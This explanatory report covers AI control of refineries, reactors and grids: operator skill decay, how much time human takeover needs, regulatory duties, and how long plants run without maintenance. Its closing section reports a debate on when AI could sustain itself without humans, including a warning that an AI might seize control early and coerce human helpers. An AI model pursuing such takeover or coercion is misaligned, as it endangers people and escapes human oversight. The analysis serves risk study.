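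| Refresher in week 2 | Steps in fixed order | Steps that depend on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% → 53% | 25% → 67% | 27% → 64% |
| Written exercises | 22% → 42% | 17% → 60% | 20% → 43% |
| One start-up, as a test | 20% → 39% | 20% → 60% | 27% → 48% |
| Four start-ups, with the manual | 20% → 26% | 13% → 35% | 24% → 35% |

Practice with the manual worked best in all three columns, although some of the differences between refreshers could be due to chance. But with the fixed sequence, even students who had practiced produced 37% less purified gas in the third week than in the first, and students with no refresher produced 75% less.

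The figures overstate the forgetting somewhat, because the first-week numbers come from each student's best of four attempts and the third-week numbers from a single attempt. The comparison between groups in the third week is more reliable. The students were also novices with about two hours of training, and a plant operator with twenty years of manual experience should forget much more slowly.

Medical studies cover longer gaps without practice, though again the skills were fairly new. *Low Frequency, High Complexity* reports that doctors' proficiency at a rare ultrasound procedure, used during cardiac arrest, fell by more than 30% after six months without practice. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, people trained in microsurgery kept about three quarters of their gain in speed and two thirds of their reduction in errors after a year. These findings support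 Bainbridge's claim that skill fades without practice, but they don't show how quickly it fades in refinery operators, who may go much longer than a year between takeovers.

### Drills, simulators and manual running

Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skill by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training on a simulator where that is impractical. A crude simulator is good enough for teaching how a process behaves, but teaching fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one.

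Manual running needn't reduce the AI's savings much. Suppose an AI saves 40% of a tower's steam, and 20 operators each run the tower by hand for two hours a month. The tower is then under manual control for 40 of about 730 hours, and the average saving falls to about 38%. Because manual running has its own risks, it makes sense to do it in steady conditions with the interlocks active. Operators therefore mostly practice the easy part of the job and need simulators to practice emergencies. Simulators can't cover faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends training general strategies instead of set responses to particular faults.

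The reply correctly describes what companies could do, but it is less convincing as a prediction. According to *What should I do now?*, refresher training is well established in aviation and shipping, while the chemical industry has no comparable standard. Plants where operators almost never have to intervene may need the most training, but their managers will find it hardest to justify the budget. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned through manual control. Operators at a plant that AI has controlled from the start will not have learned them that way.

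### How long people need

A person can take the controls long before understanding the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports that drivers in studies of partly automated cars took over in 2.72 seconds on average, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Unlike a driver, who can usually see the problem through the windshield, a control-room operator has to work it out from readings.

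Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, timed 12 crews on a full simulator of a nuclear plant. After the reactor shut down, the crews worked through two procedures to diagnose the event. Their average time ranged from 320 seconds for a total loss of feedwater to 625 seconds for an excessive demand for steam, a scenario in which a safety system had also failed. In 105 recorded exercises, there were 11 wrong diagnoses and four late ones. All 15 occurred in the three kinds of event that included complicated scenarios.

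Those crews were in a training session, so they expected trouble. *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982) found that experienced operators generally responded faster and more consistently in simulators than in real plants. However, *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions*, an early simulator exercise, found that operators generally acted within the time a draft design standard allowed. People can be a dependable backup when designers give them enough time.

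In Amazu and colleagues' experiment, 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with three failures in the formaldehyde plant. An AI assistant that detected the fault and listed recovery steps helped people react and recover faster in the two simpler cases. In the third, a loss of cooling set off a flood of alarms, and the assistant made no significant difference to the outcome. However, participants whose alarms were ranked by importance kept the reactor from overheating for longer than those without ranked alarms. Ranking alarms may therefore be a better first investment than an AI adviser, though with about 20 people in each group, the results could easily change in a larger trial.

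### A takeover with too little time

Suppose the reactor described earlier is running at 84 °C under AI control when its cooling pump begins to fail. The temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. The AI has already opened the cooling valve fully, so it can do nothing more. At 88 °C an alarm sounds and an operator takes over. At 95 °C the interlock stops the reactor.

The operator has (95 − 88) ÷ 2 = 3.5 minutes before the reactor reaches 95 °C. If a correction takes a minute to have an effect, the operator has 2.5 minutes to choose one. The fastest average diagnosis in Jung's exercises took more than five minutes. Those exercises involved a nuclear plant, which is more complicated than this reactor, but even someone twice as fast would be slightly late. Moving the alarm to 86 °C would add one minute but cause more false alarms.

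The interlock should stop the reactor in time, so the likely result is a lost batch. But the interlock is then the only protection left, because the planned human backup has provided none.

A better plan is to act before diagnosing the fault. At 88 °C, ordinary logic cuts the feed to a quarter. The reaction then releases much less heat, and the temperature rises by, say, 0.25 °C a minute, which gives the operator 28 minutes to find the failed pump and start a spare. Bainbridge similarly proposed gaining time with responses that operators have practiced until they are automatic, but software is quicker when the response is as simple as closing a valve.

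Process safety time is how long a process can go without control before it becomes dangerous. ManualsLib's *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for industrial safety controllers, requires a safety function's longest possible response time to be shorter than this. For alarms that a person answers from the control room, The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum. The reactor's original 3.5 minutes falls short of that minimum, but its new 28 minutes exceeds it.

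Somebody may also have to go to the equipment. In the hardest of Amazu and colleagues' scenarios, the control room operators couldn't repair the cooling system themselves. They had to keep the reactor safe for 18 minutes, by which time a field operator should have fixed the cooling system. A technician an hour's drive away would arrive too late, so an unattended plant needs to reach a safe state by itself.

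### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) came out on December 3, 2025, with the backing of nine agencies from seven countries. It covers most of the problems above:

- Owners should monitor their models for drift, the agencies' term for model decay, and keep validating them.
- Owners should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a fall in the AI's performance or safety. Every process with AI in it needs a way back to conventional automation or manual control.
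- Owners should limit how far AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, because of safety and delays. Problems can grow before operators notice them.
- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information.
- Staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it. Training should include checking the AI's output by other means, such as a separate sensor or the operator's own senses.

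The advice on language models still seems right for interlocks, although it is a year old and the models have improved a great deal since. Engineers can calculate and test how often a relay or valve fails to respond, but a failure rate is much harder to establish for a program whose answer may vary with the wording of a question.

Bainbridge observed that if a computer makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, nobody can check in real time whether they are correct. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest a more workable way to keep a person in the loop, in which a safety threshold, another sensor or a change in the plant's state triggers a human decision.

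The butadiene tower at Yokkaichi fits that version because it has fixed limits, active interlocks and an easy return to conventional control. The strict reading, in which a person approves every action, would rule out the tower, which provides some of the best evidence that learned control can work. The agencies give no numbers for their thresholds, so each owner has to decide how much drift is too much. They also state that all of the guidance is voluntary.

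### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, the main binding rule on AI in energy supply, classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This probably includes AI that protects a gas network from excess pressure, but not AI that only trades a battery's power. AI that runs a distillation tower in a rubber factory is outside this category.

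The company that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to step in. The supplier must design the system so that those people can stop it safely. These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as energy supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

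The Act addresses upkeep indirectly, by requiring the supplier's instructions to state the system's expected lifetime, what maintenance it needs, and how often. A supplier who writes "retrain as necessary" gives the owner very little guidance. Systems already in service when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. If retraining counted as such a change, an owner could avoid the new duties by leaving an old model alone, even when its performance is decaying and it needs retraining.

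North American grid companies have more specific duties, because regulators can fine them for breaking NERC's reliability standards. Several bear directly on fallback and upkeep:

- Protective relays need maintenance at least every six years, or every 12 for digital relays that monitor themselves.
- Control rooms need a monitor that warns operators when their alarm software fails, the protection that FirstEnergy lacked in 2003.
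- Operators of critical parts of the grid must have emergency training that uses simulation.

These standards set no interval for retraining a learned model. A grid company can therefore have a legal deadline for testing a relay but none for retraining the forecasting model used to choose which power stations start the next day.

For process plants, the central standard is IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems. Regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its legal duties, though it is not itself a law, and HSE treats the British edition as good practice at hazardous sites. *IEC 61511-1:2016* (iTeh Standards, 2016) requires maintenance procedures, periodic tests and control of modifications. According to GlobalSpec, the standard covers everything from the sensor to the shutoff valve and requires designers to consider human factors, but places no direct requirements on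 the individual operator or maintenance worker.

When a safety system relies on a person responding to an alarm, the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety and Alarm Management* (2024) counts that response as part of the system, along with the equipment that delivers the alarm and the equipment needed to respond. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the full standard applies if the owner claims that the alarm and operator together reduce a risk by more than a factor of 10. Below that, HSE still expects more training, testing and documentation than for ordinary alarms, so the owner has to do more than name an operator as the fallback in a plan.

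The learned controller usually falls outside IEC 61511 because it belongs to the ordinary control layer. An owner could test the interlock on schedule for ten years and never refit the model above it. A worse model will probably push the plant toward its limits more often. In the earlier example, the AI caused a dangerous situation once in ten years. If decay makes that once a year, an interlock that fails 1% of the time will allow an accident every 100 years instead of every 1,000, even if it is perfectly maintained and fully separate. The standard does require owners to compare how often the interlock has to act with what they assumed in the design, which gives them at least one binding reason to count trips and notice that the AI is getting worse.

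## Estimating how long a plant runs without maintenance

Suppose an AI keeps running a plant after people stop repairing the machinery, delivering supplies and updating the software. Owners are unlikely to test this on a working plant, so an estimate has to combine reliability calculations with records of equipment that runs for months between visits. Both suggest that the machinery would usually fail, or the supplies run out, before the AI failed.

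### Spare machines and repair crews

Suppose a plant has 100 essential parts, such as pumps, valves and power supplies, and stops if any one of them fails. Each part fails once in ten years on average. Together they fail 100 × 0.1 = 10 times a year, so the first failure comes after about 36 days on average. The plant has about an 8% chance of running for 90 days without stopping, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of running for a year.

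The usual remedy is redundancy, meaning a second machine that can do the job alone if the first one fails. Suppose each of two machines fails *λ* times a year, and a crew could complete *μ* repairs in a year of nonstop work. The average time until both machines are out of action is

(3*λ* + *μ*) ÷ (2*λ*²)

If each machine fails once a year on average and nobody repairs anything, the repair rate *μ* is 0 and the pair lasts an average of 1.5 years. The first failure comes after about six months, and the other machine lasts another year. If a repair takes a day, *μ* is 365 per year and the pair lasts about 180 years. One machine or the other still fails about twice a year, but the plant stops only if the second machine fails while the first is being repaired, which has a chance of about 1 in 365.

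Almost all the benefit of redundancy therefore comes from repairs. Without them, adding a third machine raises the average running time from 1.5 years to 1.8, and ten machines would average 2.9 years. Giving each of the 100 essential parts its own spare would raise the plant's average running time from 36 days to about 11 months.

These figures assume that failures are independent. If 5% of each machine's failures come from a common cause that disables both, the repaired pair lasts about 18 years instead of 180. The unrepaired pair still lasts about 1.5 years, because independent failures would soon disable both machines anyway. But neglect also creates common causes, since two pumps that share dirty oil tend to wear out together.

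The figures are also based on the assumption that an old part is no more likely to fail tomorrow than a new one, so they overstate the risk for new parts and understate it for worn ones. A filter that takes two months to clog will almost certainly last the first week, and will almost certainly fail before the end of the third month.

### Offshore platforms with few visits

Some oil and gas platforms have no permanent crew, and operators control them from another platform or from land. *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (2016), a study by the engineering consultancy Ramboll for Norway's petroleum regulator, compares five designs.

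| Design | Usual interval between visits | Maintenance hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small version of a staffed platform, with process equipment | A day to a week | No figure |
| Simple, with helicopter deck and crane | 2–4 weeks | 5,000–6,000 |
| Simple, without helicopter deck | 3–5 weeks | 1,500–3,000 |
| Minimal, without crane or process equipment | 6–24 months (theoretical) | Under 500 (theoretical) |
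| One or two wells on a tiny deck | Half a week to two weeks | No figure |

The minimal platforms can go longest between visits because their designers left out equipment that would need attention. The platforms have few instruments and are made of corrosion-resistant materials, and crews replace whole modules instead of repairing them on board. Safety equipment kept on board would require inspection visits, so crews bring items such as fire extinguishers and life rafts with them. Ramboll also advises supplying power by cable, because diesel generators cause stoppages.

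The tiny platforms in the last row are simpler still, yet crews visit them often. Most stand in shallow water near the coast, where a boat trip is easy, so designers had less reason to reduce visits. The interval between visits therefore shows how often the owner chose to send a crew, and the platform might have run much longer without one.

Oseberg H, off Norway, uses the minimal design. It started producing in October 2018, and its operator planned one or two maintenance campaigns a year, according to Equinor's *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* (2018). Equinor calls it the first unmanned platform on the Norwegian shelf, although Ramboll had counted five there two years earlier. Equinor presumably means the first with so few facilities, since the platform has no toilet. Offshore's *Unmanned Oseberg wellhead platform engineered for 25-year lifespan* attributes its low upkeep to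 corrosion-resistant alloys and the absence of processing equipment. Oil and gas flow through a pipeline to the main Oseberg platforms, which have the people and machinery to process them.

The visits also carry risks. According to Havtil, 18 people were on Oseberg H for maintenance on May 30, 2025, when a hydraulic hose coupling burst and the gangway from their ship began moving erratically. It scraped the railings and threw sparks, which led to a platform shutdown, and a rescue helicopter took everyone off. In October another coupling failed on the same gangway, and a helicopter had to collect three people. Aker BP's crews will depend on a similar gangway at Yggdrasil.

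### How often wind turbines need a technician

Wind turbines run unstaffed, but they need far more visits than Oseberg H. *Reliability and O&M key performance indicators of onshore and offshore wind turbines* (Walgern, Stratmann and colleagues, 2026) analyzed maintenance reports from 1,089 turbines in seven European countries, covering more than 4,200 combined years of operation. It counted a failure only when technicians had to replace a part. Onshore turbines averaged 3.3 failures a year, while offshore turbines averaged 4.3, or one about every 85 days. Offshore turbines are usually larger, however, and they failed less often per megawatt than onshore ones.

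Replacing parts is only some of the work. For a 5 MW offshore turbine, the rates per megawatt imply about 27 maintenance jobs a year:

| Job | Times per year | Average hours on the turbine |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a failed part | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Other corrective work | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Preventive work | 13.3 | 3.8 |

This adds up to about 78 hours a year, so technicians are on the turbine less than 1% of the time. A turbine can therefore look almost autonomous even though it depends on their work.

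If maintenance visits stopped, only one or two of every 100 offshore turbines would get through a year without a failure. Some failures don't stop a turbine, though. For example, the third most common kind offshore involves lifting gear, which technicians use for maintenance. If half of all failures left the turbine running, about 12 of the 100 would still be turning after a year.

Failure rates also vary with a turbine's age and manufacturer. In one type of turbine that Walgern and colleagues followed over time, failures were frequent in the first years, settled at a lower rate in years 5 to 8 and increased again from year 9. They call the stable period surprisingly short. One company's offshore turbines failed 1.6 to 2.4 times as often per megawatt as the other three manufacturers'.

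Better forecasting would help somewhat. *From Market Signals to Maintenance Decisions* (2026) cites statistics that attribute about 70% of offshore turbine failures to gradual wear and about 25% to unpredictable shocks. An AI could predict much of the 70% caused by wear, but somebody would still have to replace the worn parts.

### Microsoft's data center on the seabed

Microsoft's Project Natick is the best-measured case of equipment running without any repairs. In 2018 the company lowered a sealed steel tube containing 855 servers to the seabed off Scotland and left it there for 25 months and eight days. According to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, six of those servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of the 135 servers (5.9%) in a comparison group on land.

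Microsoft puts the failure rate under water at one-eighth of the rate on land. Each group had so few failures that the true rate on land could easily be anywhere from 3 to 24 times the rate under water, but the underwater servers were almost certainly more reliable. Microsoft suspected this was mainly because it had filled the tube with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and because nobody was inside to bump into the equipment. The steady temperature of the sea probably also helped.

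The arrangement of the servers mattered as much as their reliability. When one failed, Microsoft took it offline and the rest kept running. If all 855 had been essential, like the parts of the plant described earlier, the data center would have stopped after about four months on average.

Nobody maintained the equipment inside the tube, but a grid on land supplied its power and a team monitored it throughout. The electronics were also still new, and Microsoft planned to replace all the servers about every five years. The company has since ended the project, although the executive in charge of its data centers told DCD that it had worked.

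### A timeline for four sites

The arithmetic and the measured cases allow a rough timeline for four kinds of site. Assume that nobody visits and no truck arrives, but that power, gas and water keep coming through wires and pipes for as long as their suppliers last. The calculated entries use the following invented but plausible figures:

- The chemical plant uses 12 tonnes of raw material an hour, from a tank that holds 1,440 tonnes.
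- The gas power station has 100 essential parts, each of which fails once in ten years.
- The solar site has 50 inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, and each fails once in ten years.
- The grid has 100 such gas power stations and needs 70 of them at peak demand.

| Time without people | Site | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Grid | Relays and frequency control keep working | Observed every day |
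| First hours | Gas power station | Automatic control keeps the units running | Observed in Shanghai |
| First hours | Solar and battery site | Generation continues without contact with operators | Observed at solar farms in Poland |
| Any day | Chemical plant | An interlock trips and nobody is there to reset it | Conjectured |
| Day 5 | Chemical plant | The raw material runs out | Calculated |
| Day 13 | Grid | Fewer than 70 power stations still work | Calculated |
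| Day 36 | Gas power station | The first essential part fails | Calculated |
| First months | Gas power station | Air filters clog and water-treatment chemicals run out | Conjectured |
| Year 1 | Solar and battery site | About 45 of the 50 inverters still work | Calculated |
| First years | Solar and battery site | Dust and faults in battery cooling cut output | Conjectured |
| Year 5 | Solar and battery site | About 30 of the 50 inverters still work | Calculated |
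| After some years | Grid | Trees reach the power lines | Observed in Ohio in 2003, but the timing is conjectured |

The chemical plant stops first because it runs out of supplies, and a better AI could make them last longer only by running the plant more slowly. An interlock could stop the plant even earlier. Ramboll notes that many unstaffed platforms may need somebody on site to reset them after some kinds of shutdown. The minimal design avoids this with cameras and a remote reset, which would be one of the cheapest ways to extend an unattended run.

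The grid fails sooner than its average power station because it can spare only 30 stations, and some fail much earlier than the 36-day average. With a reserve of 50 stations, the grid would last about 25 days. Cutting off some customers would have the same effect as a larger reserve, so a grid might keep a few important sites supplied for considerably longer.

The solar site lasts longest because it needs no fuel and its inverters work in parallel, like Microsoft's servers. But many solar inverters switch off when the grid loses power. Unless the site can run separately from the grid, it could stop on day 13 with nearly all its inverters in working order. An AI running in a distant data center would lose grid power at about the same time and have only whatever backup power was available there.

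Timelines for all of society have even less evidence behind them. The Roko Report, a newsletter, puts the first failures of data center cooling on day seven after everyone disappears, but this is pure conjecture. The table above also leaves out model decay and software faults such as full disks, either of which could stop a plant sooner.

### What robots repair in 2026

Robots could change these numbers if they did the repairs, but so far they are much better at finding faults than fixing them. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has tested robots that drive themselves around large solar farms looking for hotspots, dust, damage and loose hardware, according to PV Tech's *CSIRO's thermal-sensing robots detect solar module faults in landmark Australian trial* (2026). The robots record what needs maintenance, but people still have to do it. Other robots have installed panels at Australian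 projects. Replacing one failed panel in an old row is probably harder than building a new row, but it seems like a natural next step.

Some robots do physical repairs. LEBO Robotics, a Japanese company, has one that clings to a wind turbine's blade and sands, cleans and coats the worn surface. The company already sells this as a service, but a person operates the robot remotely. In September it announced that it was developing a version that would assess and repair the blade by itself, according to the technology site ASCII.

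Offshore work is at an earlier stage. The goal of AEROSUB, a European research project, is for flying, floating and underwater robots to inspect and maintain wind farms together, and the project has defined six demonstrations. For now, technicians climb the towers and divers may still have to inspect foundations, according to Renewable Energy Magazine's *The Next Bottleneck In Offshore Wind Isn't Installation. It's Maintenance* (2026).

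None of these robots deals with the parts that fail most often in a turbine. In Walgern and colleagues' data, those include the mechanism that turns the blades, the control system and the power converter. An average replacement takes under three hours, so the amount of work is probably not the main obstacle. A robot would have to get into a cramped space, find the fault among dozens of systems, bring the right part and fit it. The robot would also need maintenance, and if it broke down as often as the turbine, the owner would have to keep repairing both.

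### Could AI keep its own power, chips and factories going?

A much larger version of the same question is whether AI systems could survive without people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluator METR, defined a "self-sufficient AI population" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in early 2026. She meant AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power supply, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines and buildings and eventually mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch new chips.

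Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with 50 years as his median estimate and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. They argued it out in an interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

Cotra argues that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of them a year, and better AI could make them useful quickly. Cotra expects companies to train AI on the skills of chip factory workers, because these factories can't keep up with demand and automating them would be very profitable. A sufficiently general AI could learn jobs it hadn't been trained on by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving by trial and error. Cotra also thinks a very intelligent AI might do without robots by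 inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do.

Lee accepts that the AI needed to control humanoid robots might be ready within ten years, but he doubts that their bodies will be. Human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal when cut, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor isn't worth building. Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than using a humanoid robot. The remaining jobs are scattered across mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces worldwide.

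He also points to tacit knowledge, know-how nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories.

The number of robots needed matters less to this disagreement than it seems to. Cotra thinks millions would be enough, while Lee talks about 100 million to a billion. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, the total would reach about 10 million after ten years, 100 million about three years later, and a billion about three years after that. So even Lee's highest number would delay self-sufficiency by only six or seven years, if the robots lasted and production kept doubling.

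Durability makes a bigger difference. Suppose building a robot takes 200 days of robot labor, from mining to final assembly. A robot that works for 2,000 days could build ten successors, but one that wears out after 100 days can't replace itself, however intelligent its software is. AI might design a sturdier robot, and Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if somebody redesigned the world's machines for them.

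Lee's point about the last few percent is the hardest to answer because a supply chain, like the plant with 100 essential parts, needs all of its steps. Production stops even if robots can do 99 of 100. The chain is also very long. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the smallest technological system that can physically reproduce itself is the entire economy. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would learn the remaining steps together, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

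The maintenance records support Lee's view on timing. A self-sufficient AI would have to repair every kind of machine it depends on, and in 2026 robots are only beginning to repair the surface of a turbine blade. But a less than 10% chance of such an AI within 20 years seems too low for someone who thinks the intelligence could arrive within 10, since much of the remaining work would be engineering that the AI could speed up.

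AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants. Cotra agrees that an AI would need to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, but warns that it could take control earlier and make people do the physical work. She guesses that current AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to recruit or coerce enough helpers. She wants someone to work out the real figure and track it every year.
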